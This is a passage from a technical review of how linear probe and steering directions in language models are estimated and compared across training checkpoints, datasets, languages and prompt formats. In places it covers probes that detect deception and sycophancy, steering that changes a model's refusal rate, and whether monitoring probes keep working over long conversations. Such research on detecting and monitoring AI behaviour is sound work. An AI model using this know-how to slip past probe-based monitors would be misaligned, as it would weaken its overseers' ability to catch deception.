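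Most probes also have a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, and its strength affects the direction. For example, adding a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ in the discriminant makes its direction a multiple of (1 + λ, −0.9). The cosine between this direction and the mean difference rises from 0.74 without a penalty to 0.91 for λ = 1 and above 0.99 for λ = 10. Two researchers can therefore report different probe directions because they chose different penalties.

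### More dimensions than examples

A small training set may not determine a probe's direction. Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes, for instance, had 2,049 parameters and were trained on 64 sentences. Requiring a score of exactly 1 for each moral sentence and −1 for each neutral one gives 64 equations. Unless the activations are linearly dependent, these equations have solutions for any labels, even random ones, and the solutions form a space of 2,049 − 64 = 1,985 dimensions.

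Adding any vector perpendicular to all 64 training activations to a probe's weights leaves every training score unchanged. If the added vector is also perpendicular to the original weights, the probe's direction changes by 45 degrees when the two are equally long, and by 84 degrees when the added vector is ten times as long. The original and modified probes would make identical predictions on the training sentences but different ones on new sentences, whose activations usually have some component along the added vector.

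The training procedure then determines the solution. A weight penalty favours solutions with a small norm. Plain gradient descent without a penalty never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every training activation, so part of a random start remains in the final direction. The discriminant uses the inverse of a covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when there are too few examples. A matrix estimated from 64 sentences in two classes has a rank of at most 62, so in 2,048 dimensions the researcher has to regularise it before inverting it.

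The difference-in-means method avoids the problem because it always gives one answer and involves no training, although sampling noise still affects that answer.

### How much the estimators differ in practice

Said and colleagues compared the split-half agreement of mean-difference and probe directions, using the same layer and the same twenty divisions of the evaluation topics for both. They trained a separate logistic probe on each half. The table gives their results at the final token, with the mean-difference figure first.

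| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.858 / 0.516 | 0.708 / 0.298 | 0.105 / −0.016 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.877 / 0.676 | 0.764 / 0.292 | 0.432 / 0.180 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.812 / 0.397 | 0.609 / 0.148 | 0.216 / 0.116 |
| AfroLlama | 0.741 / 0.481 | 0.590 / 0.332 | 0.365 / 0.133 |

Mean differences agreed better in all 23 eligible combinations of model, language and token choice, including those that averaged over all tokens. The 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in 17. Five of the other six were in Yoruba, where both kinds of direction were often barely reproducible.

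The comparison somewhat favours mean differences, because Said and colleagues chose each layer for the agreement of its mean differences and did not repeat this selection for probes. They also tried only one penalty strength, and a stronger one would probably have made the probes more reproducible by moving them towards the class averages. Higher agreement does not make a direction more accurate, since a method that ignored the data and always returned the same vector would have perfect agreement.

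Reblitz-Richardson compared the probe direction with the mean difference for each of the six moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B. The cosine between the two, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.67 to 0.72. Both methods used the same training pairs, so different samples do not explain the gap of about 45 degrees. Yet both kinds of direction ranked the moral sentence above its neutral partner in more than 90% of pairs from a separate set of narrative dilemmas. The six mean differences also resembled one another more than the six probe directions did (an average cosine of 0.41 against 0.22 at the first layer), so Reblitz-Richardson suggests that mean differences capture more of what all moral content has in common.

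A third method, principal component analysis of the pair differences, finds the axis along which the differences vary most. Its directions were very different from the probe directions, with absolute cosines of only 0.07 to 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the small number of pairs. Another possible cause is that standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average, which here is the mean difference itself.

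For example, the differences for the three invented reviews are (5, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), which average (4, 3). Subtracting the average leaves (1, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which vary most along (1, −1). That axis has a cosine of 0.14 with the mean difference. Without the subtraction, the first principal component is (0.80, 0.60), almost exactly the direction of the mean difference.

The choice of tokens also matters. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used five probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These were a mean difference and a logistic probe for the last token, the same two for the average of all tokens, and a logistic probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

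They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it. For deception, on examples like the training data, the last-token mean-difference probe reached 0.948 and the last-token logistic probe reached 0.996. On AI Liar, a set of 54 examples built from other scenarios, the order reversed, with 0.959 for the mean-difference probe and 0.818 for the logistic probe. Both probes read the same token at the same layer, so their AUROCs could differ only because their directions differed.

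For sycophancy, the training replies mostly followed a template and differed only near the end. The mean difference at the last token scored 0.976 on test examples of the same kind. Averaging over all tokens, most of which did not differ, lowered the score to 0.928. The estimator was the same in both cases, so the better direction came from the choice of token.

Bajwa and Poesio also calculated the cosine between each pair of the five directions for each behaviour, and took a value well below 1 as a sign that the directions were really different. But preprocessing can also produce a low cosine. They trained their logistic probes on standardised activations, in which every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, but computed the mean differences from the original activations. If two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a probe with weights (1, 1) on the standardised activations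 has weights (1, 0.1) on the original ones. The cosine between these two weight vectors is 0.77.

Said and colleagues converted their probe weights back to the original coordinates before calculating cosines. Bajwa and Poesio describe scaling the directions to length one and aligning their signs, but do not mention this conversion. If they omitted it, the cosines between their mean differences and logistic probes would partly reflect the change of units.

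### What a cosine depends on

Standardisation is one example of a more general problem. A model's outputs do not determine the coordinates of its activation space, and cosines depend on the coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the argument for the last layer, where the model scores each possible next word $y$ by the dot product of a context vector $\lambda(x)$ and a word vector $\gamma(y)$. For any invertible matrix $A$ and constant vector $\gamma_0$, one can define new vectors

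$$\ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x), \qquad g(y) = A(\gamma(y) - \gamma_0)$$

Their dot product is $\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y) - \lambda(x)\cdot\gamma_0$. The second term is the same for every word, so it cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities. The new vectors therefore give the same predictions as the old ones, but the angles between word vectors can change. For example, if $A$ maps (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1), two word directions that were perpendicular end up 45 degrees apart.

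In the earlier covariance example, rescaling the space so that the noise within each class has a variance of 1 in every direction raises the cosine between the mean difference and the discriminant's weights from 0.74 to 1. The rescaling multiplies the mean difference by $A = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, and the weights have to be multiplied by $A^{-\top} = \Sigma^{1/2}$ to give every example the same score as before. Both vectors become $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$. The 42-degree angle between the two estimators was therefore a result of using the ordinary dot product in the original coordinates.

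Park and colleagues responded to this problem by looking for an inner product that reflects the structure of language. A general inner product has the form $u^\top M v$, and the ordinary dot product is the case where $M$ is the identity matrix. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, a poster on the work, states that what they call a causal inner product must be zero between any two concepts that can vary independently. A word's language (French or English) and its gender (masculine or feminine) are two such concepts, so their directions should count as perpendicular.

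Park and colleagues estimate $M$ as the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors across the model's vocabulary. $M$ plays a similar role to $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the discriminant, but it describes variation between words instead of among activations within a class. Multiplying a concept's word-side vector by $M$ gives its context-side vector, so one set of counterfactual word pairs can provide both a probe and a steering vector.

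The causal inner product is difficult to use as a general standard for two reasons. It comes from the word vectors at the model's output, so applying it to a direction from a middle layer requires assuming how the two spaces correspond. The perpendicular directions it is meant to produce may also be weak evidence of meaningful structure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critiques this work and a follow-up on categories and hierarchies, argues that the same geometry appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so an inner product near zero between two concepts would be unsurprising even if it had nothing to do with their meaning.

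Some properties stay the same under a change of coordinates. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, a claim that two directions are 30 degrees apart still holds after a rotation but may not after other invertible changes of coordinates, while a claim that some linear probe can read the concept holds after either.

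### Comparing a direction before and after training

Researchers often compute a direction on one checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and want to use it on a later one. To test whether it still works, they can recompute the direction from the same texts at the later checkpoint and take the cosine between the two directions. They can also apply the old direction to the later checkpoint's activations and check whether it still separates the classes.

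Both tests can fail even if the concept is unchanged. Suppose training rotated the activation space of the invented reviews by 90 degrees and every later matrix in the model compensated, so the output stayed the same. The sentiment direction would change from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8), and the cosine between the two would be 0. If we applied the old direction to the rotated activations, the positive reviews would score 1.2, −2.6 and 0.2, and the negative ones −0.2, −2.0 and 1.0. Both groups average −0.4, so the old direction would no longer seem to represent sentiment at all.

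To check whether further training rotated the whole activation space, one can run ordinary text unrelated to the concept through the checkpoints from before and after training, then find the rotation that best maps the old activations onto the new ones. If this rotation also maps the old concept direction onto the new one, the change was shared by the whole space. Otherwise, something more specific to the concept may have changed. A simpler check is to compare the angles between several concept directions before and after training, because a rotation preserves these angles.

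The two tests can also disagree. In the previous section's noise model, a direction with a cosine of only 0.24 to the true one still ranked nearly every pair correctly, because the noise was spread over thousands of dimensions. An old probe can therefore keep working after the direction has turned by 70 degrees or more. Estimating both directions from the same sentences can also raise the cosine above what separate samples would give, because any peculiarity of those sentences can affect the estimates at both checkpoints.

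### Harmfulness directions through the training of Olmo 3

Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, applied both tests to 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from Ai2. The checkpoints covered pre-training, from the randomly initialised model to the base model, and three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training with DPO, and the final Instruct model. For each of seven categories of harm, such as violence, hate speech and privacy violation, they took 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 ordinary instructions. The direction was the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15, chosen because it gave the highest AUROC for general harmfulness in the Instruct model.

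The checkpoints fell into three blocks by cosine similarity: early and middle pre-training, late pre-training up to the base model, and post-training. Directions were similar within each block and less similar across blocks. In every category, the largest single change came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. The direction then changed little through the rest of post-training. Maruyama and Pace caution that they do not know how many training steps separate the base model from the fine-tuned checkpoint, so the change may be large partly because there was a lot of training between them. Because the layer was fixed, a concept that became clearer at another layer could also appear to have changed direction.

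Directions from earlier checkpoints nevertheless often separated harmful from harmless prompts on later ones. Those from 1,000 and 10,000 steps into pre-training did so throughout pre-training, but did worse after post-training. Directions from about 80,000 steps onwards worked well on both later pre-training and post-training checkpoints, despite the large change at fine-tuning. Post-training directions also began to work on pre-training checkpoints from around the same point.

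This is weaker evidence of a lasting harmfulness direction than it seems, because the test was too easy. The AUROC on the same kind of prompts was already very high in the randomly initialised model. Even there, different tokens have different vectors, so a direction can separate two sets of prompts that use different words. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts with other vocabulary, the early AUROC in some categories fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. In the untrained model, the AUROC fell to near chance on a set whose harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones with only the harmful content replaced. Maruyama and Pace used the original prompts to test old directions on new checkpoints, so the directions may have kept working because they detected the same words.

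They also used directions from earlier checkpoints to steer the Instruct model. Without steering, it refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made its answers incoherent. Pre-training directions from about 100,000 steps onwards changed the refusal rate fairly predictably, so a direction found before fine-tuning kept some influence afterwards. Post-training directions had a much larger effect at small coefficients.

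Maruyama and Pace suggest that the directions changed mainly because the whole representation space changed, since the seven categories changed at the same points and the average activations for harmless and harmful prompts moved at the same time. They leave open whether a rotation could explain the change at fine-tuning, but another of their results implies that it cannot be the whole explanation. At that transition, the directions for privacy violation and hate speech moved closer to the general harmfulness direction, and a rotation of the whole space would have preserved those angles. An uneven stretching of the space could still have changed them without any change specific to harmfulness.

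### Moral directions in early pre-training

Reblitz-Richardson measured the angles between the six moral directions at each of 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, but did not compare directions from different checkpoints. The figures below are averages over layers 6 to 15.

| Training step | Average cosine between the six directions | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
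| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | about 0.97 |

The average cosine reached roughly its final level by step 2,000, while the probes were still improving. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the layout of moral concepts forms early in training and the representations within it then strengthen. *Beyond the Black Box* similarly describes a study of intermediate checkpoints in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pre-training.

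Part of the early rise may come from better estimates of the directions. Independent noise lowers the cosine between two estimated directions. If two true directions had a cosine of 0.34 and each estimate had a cosine of 0.5 with its true direction, the measured cosine would be only about 0.34 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.09. As the moral signal grew relative to the noise, the measured cosine would rise even if the true angles stayed the same. Reblitz-Richardson ran the bootstrap on the finished model, so it did not measure how noisy the directions were at step 1,000.

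The trajectory also does not show whether the individual directions moved. All six could have rotated together by 90 degrees between steps 5,000 and 36,000 without changing the average cosine. A probe for care or loyalty trained at step 5,000 could therefore fail at step 36,000 even if the angles between the six directions had hardly changed.

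## Whether directions agree across datasets, formats and languages

The two tests used to compare directions across checkpoints also work across topics, formats and languages. The cosine between the old and new directions measures geometric agreement, and how well the old direction separates the classes in the new context measures transfer. A concept can score high on one test and low on the other.

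### Parallelism and transfer

Neuroscientists have names for both measures. Suppose a network sees squares and circles, some red and some blue, and the concept is shape. Let $\delta_{\text{red}}$ be the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, and let $\delta_{\text{blue}}$ be the same difference for blue shapes. The parallelism score is the cosine between them:

$$p = \frac{\delta_{\text{red}}\cdot\delta_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert\delta_{\text{red}}\rVert\,\lVert\delta_{\text{blue}}\rVert}$$

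A score of 1 means that changing the shape moves the average activation in the same direction whatever the colour. With more than two contexts, one can average the score over all pairs of contexts. The corresponding transfer measure, cross-condition generalisation performance, is how well a classifier trained to tell squares from circles on red examples alone does so on blue ones.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive a formula that connects the two. They use $\delta_{\text{red}}$, scaled to length one, as the probe and assume that the scores of the blue examples are roughly normally distributed within each class, with standard deviation $\sigma$. They also place the cut-off halfway between the two blue classes. The error rate on blue examples is then about

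$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert\delta_{\text{blue}}\rVert}{2\sigma}\,p\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The formula fitted a small network that Yang and colleagues trained on artificial data. In recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, they also found that both measures rose together. For two concepts, whether an object is natural and whether it has limbs, parallelism and transfer were both higher in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier visual area.

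In the formula, the error depends on parallelism and also on how far apart the classes are in the new context, relative to the noise along the old direction.

### How the measures come apart

As an invented example, suppose the noise is equally strong in every direction and the class averages in the new context are 8 standard deviations apart. If the old and new directions have a cosine of 0.3, they are 73 degrees apart, but the new classes are still 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 standard deviations apart along the old direction. A cut-off halfway between them classifies Φ(1.2), or 88%, of the new examples correctly, and the AUROC is 0.96.

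Now suppose the new classes are only 2 standard deviations apart but the cosine is 0.9. The separation along the old direction is 1.8 standard deviations and the accuracy is 82%. The old direction is much closer to the new one than in the first case, but its accuracy is lower because the concept is harder to read in this context. Even a probe trained there would reach only 84%, compared with more than 99.9% in the first case. The accuracy of a transferred probe is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy of a probe trained in the new context.

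Transfer can also fail when the directions are identical. Suppose that in the old format the negative and positive classes have average scores of 0 and 8 standard deviations, with a cut-off at 4. If the new format adds 8 to every score, the averages become 8 and 16. The cosine is 1 and the classes are as far apart as before, but nearly every example is above the cut-off, so accuracy falls to 50%. Moving the cut-off to 12 restores it. AUROC does not detect this problem because it depends only on how the examples rank within the new context, and neither does the formula above, which applies only once the cut-off has been moved.

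Unlike cosine similarity, transfer between two contexts can also be asymmetric. If the classes are 8 standard deviations apart in one context and 2 in the other, a direction learned in the second can work well in the first, while a direction learned in the first works poorly in the second.

### Correcting for estimation noise

Noise in the two estimates also lowers the cosine between contexts. Under the noise model, each estimate has a cosine of $\sqrt{g(r)}$ with its own true direction, where $r$ is the split-half agreement in that context and $g$ is the Spearman–Brown correction. Multiplying the true cosine by both values gives the cosine to expect:

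$$\text{expected cosine} = \text{true cosine} \times \sqrt{g(r_A)\,g(r_B)}$$

If split-half agreement is 0.6 in one context and 0.4 in the other, then $g$ is 0.75 and 0.57, and the square root of their product is about 0.65. Two contexts with the same true direction would therefore show a cosine of only about 0.65. A measured cosine of 0.52 would correspond to a true cosine of 0.52/0.65 = 0.8, so the measured value would make the concept look much less consistent than it is.

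The correction needs reasonably stable directions and errors that are independent between the contexts. If agreement is low, a small error in $r$ greatly changes the result, and the corrected cosine can exceed 1. If both datasets contain the same peculiarities, the errors point in similar directions and raise the measured cosine, so the correction overstates how similar the true directions are.

### Native and translated texts

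Said and colleagues compared sentiment directions computed from four versions of the text pairs in both Hausa and Yoruba: pairs written by native speakers, human translations of the English pairs, machine translations of the English pairs, and native pairs machine-translated into English and back. For every version, they used the same fifteen topics and the layer they had selected on native text.

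Directions from the human translations had a median cosine of 0.338 with the native direction. The median was 0.398 for the machine translations and 0.756 for the native pairs translated into English and back. Each median covers fifteen combinations of model, language and token choice. The table gives the values for the final token, with the cosine expected if the true directions were identical in brackets.

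| Model and language | Human translation | Machine translation | Into English and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, Hausa | 0.464 (0.641) | 0.524 (0.772) | 0.889 (0.814) |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Hausa | 0.429 (0.737) | 0.576 (0.819) | 0.926 (0.856) |
| Gemma 4 12B, Hausa | 0.362 (0.631) | 0.375 (0.704) | 0.785 (0.744) |
| AfroLlama, Hausa | 0.465 (0.650) | 0.550 (0.717) | 0.852 (0.734) |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Yoruba | 0.058 (0.082) | 0.296 (0.258) | 0.437 (0.267) |
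| Gemma 4 E4B, Yoruba | 0.327 (0.389) | 0.364 (0.643) | 0.675 (0.504) |
| Gemma 4 12B, Yoruba | 0.240 (0.287) | 0.291 (0.441) | 0.517 (0.290) |
| AfroLlama, Yoruba | 0.285 (0.377) | 0.158 (0.570) | 0.625 (0.473) |

The expected values change the interpretation. Human translation has the lowest median cosine, but it also gave the least stable directions in fourteen of the fifteen combinations, so its expected cosines are low too. Said and colleagues could calculate a 95% interval for the gap between expected and measured cosine in twelve combinations, and all twelve intervals include zero. For machine translation, the measured cosine is clearly below the expected one in seven of fifteen. The evidence that the direction really differs from the native one is therefore stronger for machine translation, even though its median cosine is higher. (These intervals do not allow for the number of comparisons.)

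The intervals for human translation are too wide to show whether the directions are the same or different. For E4B in Hausa, the gap between 0.429 and 0.737 is large, but the interval for that gap runs from −0.175 to 0.789.

Translation into English and back exceeded the expected value in all fifteen combinations. Said and colleagues do not treat this as independent confirmation of the native direction, because the back-translated sentences come from the native ones. If the native sentences about a topic are unusually long or emphatic, their back-translations probably are too, and both estimates share the resulting error. The human and machine translations also cover the same topics as the native pairs, so their errors may be partly shared. Said and colleagues therefore treat the expected value as a reference point, not as an upper limit or a test of whether two directions are equal.

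The low cosines also cannot be attributed to translation alone. The human and machine translations were made from English pairs written by other people, so they differ from the native pairs in content as well as wording. A second set of native pairs by new writers would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in content. All of these comparisons are between texts in the same language, so they do not test whether Hausa and English share a sentiment direction.

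### Truth directions across statements and questions

Researchers have looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. How useful it is for detecting lies or checking facts depends on whether it works for more than one kind of sentence. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by training probes on affirmative statements about one of six topics, such as cities, inventors or chemical symbols, and testing them on negated versions of the same statements.

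Negation is a hard test because it reverses the label but hardly changes the words. A probe might learn only that "Paris" and "France" go together. It would correctly classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is in Spain" as false, but it would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true, so its AUROC on negated statements would fall below 0.5.

The results depended on the model. Bao and colleagues counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on negated statements was above 0.5.

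| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that earlier failures to transfer across negation were due to the models, not the probes. Their evidence is that they found almost no difference between four kinds of probe, including a mean difference and a small neural network, from the chat version of Llama 2 13B onwards. However, the failure of Llama 2 7B may partly reflect the choice of layer. They picked the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class, and for this model only one topic had a clear peak in that ratio.

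The threshold for success is low. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.55 means that the class means are 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the best cut-off would classify only 54% of statements correctly. Even a high AUROC would not show that affirmative and negated statements have the same truth direction, since the invented directions had an AUROC of 0.96 despite being 73 degrees apart. The experiment measured transfer, so it supports the claim that the old direction carries some information about truth in negated statements. Showing that the direction is consistent would also require computing it from the negated statements and comparing the two.

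Bao and colleagues also trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using all the simple statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". The probes transferred to both. For three topics the probes did better on "and", and Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" is harder for the model to interpret.

A direction could succeed here by tracking only how many of a sentence's two halves are true, without the model working out whether the whole sentence is true. A true "and" sentence has two true halves and a false one has at most one, while a true "or" sentence has at least one and a false one has none. Within each kind, the direction would therefore rank every true sentence above every false one, giving an AUROC of 1. But the cut-off would have to fall between one and two true halves for "and" and between zero and one for "or", so testing both kinds with a single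 cut-off would rule out this explanation.

A control experiment shows that the probes pick up something the model learned in training. With random weights, the AUROC for statements about animal classes was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. Maruyama and Pace's harmfulness directions, however, separated harmful from ordinary prompts even in an untrained model. The true and false statements about animals probably use much the same words, so a random network has little basis for separating them.

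Bao and colleagues also report that probes trained on simple statements transfer to question answering, including when the prompt contains worked examples or the answer depends on a supplied text.

### Seven prompts for one behaviour

Braun tested whether the format of the training prompt changes a steering vector. He varied whether the prompt begins with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, includes five example answers, and ends with the answer already filled in. Leaving out all three elements would make the two prompts in a pair identical, so he used the other seven combinations. For each of the 36 datasets, he computed one vector per combination from 250 pairs and used it to steer Llama 2 7B Chat on 500 other questions.

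Vectors for the same behaviour from two different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. The vectors from the three prompt types that filled in the answer and also added an instruction, examples or both were the most similar, with cosines from 0.61 to 0.86. Sampling noise explains little of the variation, because under the noise model fitted earlier to Braun's convergence curves, vectors from two independent samples of 250 pairs with the same prompt type would have a cosine of about 0.91.

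Part of the difference comes from which token the activation is taken from. If the prompt includes the answer, the activation comes from the answer token, where the model is about to produce a closing bracket. If the prompt leaves the answer out, the activation comes from the end of the question, where the model is about to choose the answer. Braun suggests that these two steps use different representations.

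Despite the low cosines, all seven types shifted the model's preferences in the intended direction on average, but for each type, 29% to 43% of questions shifted the wrong way. No type was clearly the best. The types tended to succeed on the same datasets, with many correlations above 0.8. Braun infers that the vectors are different linear approximations of the same behaviour, and that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, not on the prompt.

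Two nearly perpendicular vectors could steer equally well if only the part they share influenced the answer. Suppose each vector has length one and is the sum of a part shared by all prompt types and a part specific to its own type, and that the specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.07, the shared part has a length of √0.07, or about 0.26.

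But in that case they would also shift each question by the same amount, and Braun's results contradict this. The correlations between prompt types were much more mixed across individual questions than across datasets, and the vector from prompts with only the five examples correlated negatively with many of the others. So the specific parts probably affect the answers, but their effects partly cancel out when averaged over 500 questions. Someone who needs to steer a particular answer cannot assume that the prompt types are interchangeable.

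The evidence is limited to one model and one layer. Braun also tested every vector on questions formatted like the simplest filled-in prompts, which may favour vectors from similar prompts.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

The attention part of a transformer layer has several heads, which each add their output to the residual stream. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared two ways of choosing heads to represent a relation such as "antonym". The model has to infer the relation from examples in the prompt, such as hot → cold and big → small, and apply it to a new word. The study used seven relations in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice English questions, with 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

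A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the few attention heads that most affect the answer. To find these heads, the researchers scrambled the examples in a prompt so they no longer followed a relation, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

A concept vector is also a sum of head outputs, but the researchers chose the heads for consistency. For each head, they calculated the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts, then measured how strongly these cosines correlated with a table containing 1 for pairs with the same relation and 0 for other pairs, regardless of format. They kept the heads with the highest correlations. In Llama 3.1 70B, none of the twenty heads ranked highest for consistency were among the twenty ranked highest for causal effect.

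Function vectors grouped the prompts by format. In the same model, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, even though the relations differed. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors grouped the prompts mainly by relation, though they kept some information about format. This difference is partly a result of the method, because the researchers chose the heads for concept vectors by how well they grouped prompts by relation.

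Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors contain no version of the relation that a linear method could read in the same way across formats, but the cosines do not establish this on their own. A function vector is a sum of raw outputs, so it still includes whatever all prompts in a format have in common. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, where each relation has the same part in both formats and all the different parts are perpendicular. Two different relations in the same format then have a cosine of 0.9, and the same relation in two formats has a cosine of 0.1, which is close to the reported pattern. Subtracting each format's average over all relations would raise the second cosine to 1. A parallelism score avoids the problem because it compares differences between relations, such as antonym minus synonym, across formats.

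One of their own experiments suggests that the formats do share some information the model can use. When they inserted attention head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled open-ended English prompts, the most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 on average. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, with a largest increase of 0.02.

To test steering, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that mixed examples of two tasks, such as English antonyms and translation into French, followed by a new word. Without steering, the model usually translated the word. For "salty", it gave 49% probability to the beginning of a French word and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added antonym vectors from each format.

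| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French antonyms ("su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux"), and the one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the bracket that opens an answer such as "(b)". The concept vector favoured the English antonym in all three cases. The table covers only one word, at the layer with the strongest effect, but the wider results were similar. Function vectors had larger effects than concept vectors when the formats matched, but their effects weakened more when the formats differed.

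Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem able to strengthen a task already in the prompt but not to introduce a new one. At least for these two ways of choosing heads, then, the vectors that were more consistent across formats had weaker causal effects.

Consistency also depends on the concept. An earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found average concept-vector similarities of about 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions for relations such as antonym, but no consistent representation of "previous" and "next". Prompts about these relations grouped by whether they involved familiar lists, such as weekdays, or by whether the items were letters or words.

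### Separating the shared part from the rest

If a direction mixes a concept with its context, one remedy is to compute it in several contexts and keep what they share. For two contexts, the split follows from the differences themselves. Let $s$ be half the sum of the two differences and $q$ half of the first minus the second, so that

$$\delta_A = s + q, \qquad \delta_B = s - q$$

The vector $s$ is the effect of the concept averaged over the contexts, and $q$ is the part that reverses between them. If the two differences are equally long, $s$ and $q$ are perpendicular and the parallelism score is

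$$p = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2 - \lVert q\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert q\rVert^2}$$

Yang and colleagues use this split in their theory, treating $s$ as signal and $q$ as noise. A score of 0.3 means that $s$ accounts for 65% of the squared length of each difference, so the cosine between $s$ and each difference is √0.65, or 0.81. In the earlier example, where the classes are 8 standard deviations apart, the direction of $s$ would separate them by 6.4 standard deviations in both contexts, while the direction from one context would separate the classes in the other by only 2.4.

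This does not guarantee success in a third context, because $s$ can still contain features specific to the first two. To see how much additional contexts help, return to the model in which every direction consists of a part common to all contexts and a specific part perpendicular to everything else. If any two of these directions have a cosine of $\rho$, the average of $k$ of them has a cosine with the direction in a new context of

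$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{(1+(k-1)\rho)/k}}$$

The table applies this to ρ = 0.3, again with classes 8 standard deviations apart and the cut-off halfway between them.

| Training contexts | Cosine with the new direction | Separation in the new context | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 3.0 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 3.9 | 98% |
| No limit | 0.55 | 4.4 | 99% |

The cosine never exceeds √0.3, or about 0.55, because averaging across contexts cannot recover the part of the direction that is specific to the new context. Adding examples from the same context reduces sampling noise but does not remove what is specific to that context, so an average over many reviews still contains whatever is specific to reviews. The choice of contexts also matters, since ten datasets that all use multiple-choice questions share a format as well as a concept, and averaging would keep both.

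Yang and colleagues tried to make directions more consistent by changing the network instead of the data. They proved that, in a simplified network with very wide layers, two common types of nonlinear function can lower a concept's parallelism score but cannot raise it. They therefore removed the nonlinear function from the multilayer perceptron just before where they read the activations. In Gemma 4 E2B, they tested 18 bilingual concepts, such as the difference between English and Spanish, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". The parallelism score rose for all 18, and probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17, but transfer accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

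## Whether a fixed direction keeps its meaning during a conversation

The contexts in the previous section were separate datasets, so researchers could compute a new direction for each one. In a conversation, the context changes with every message, and someone monitoring a chatbot usually has a single probe, fitted in advance on short prompts. If the probe starts to make mistakes at the twentieth turn, the mistakes have at least three possible causes, which need different remedies.

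### Rotation, shift and crossing

Suppose a probe scores answers to yes/no questions for truth. Before the conversation, activations average (2, 0) for true answers and (−2, 0) for false answers, so the direction is (1, 0) and the cut-off is 0. The table gives invented values for these averages after a long conversation.

| Event | Questions | True answers | False answers | Scores along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
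| Rotation | All | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 0 and 0 |
| Shift | All | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 and 1 |
| Crossing | Unrelated to the conversation | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2 and −2 |
| Crossing | About the conversation | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | −2 and 2 |

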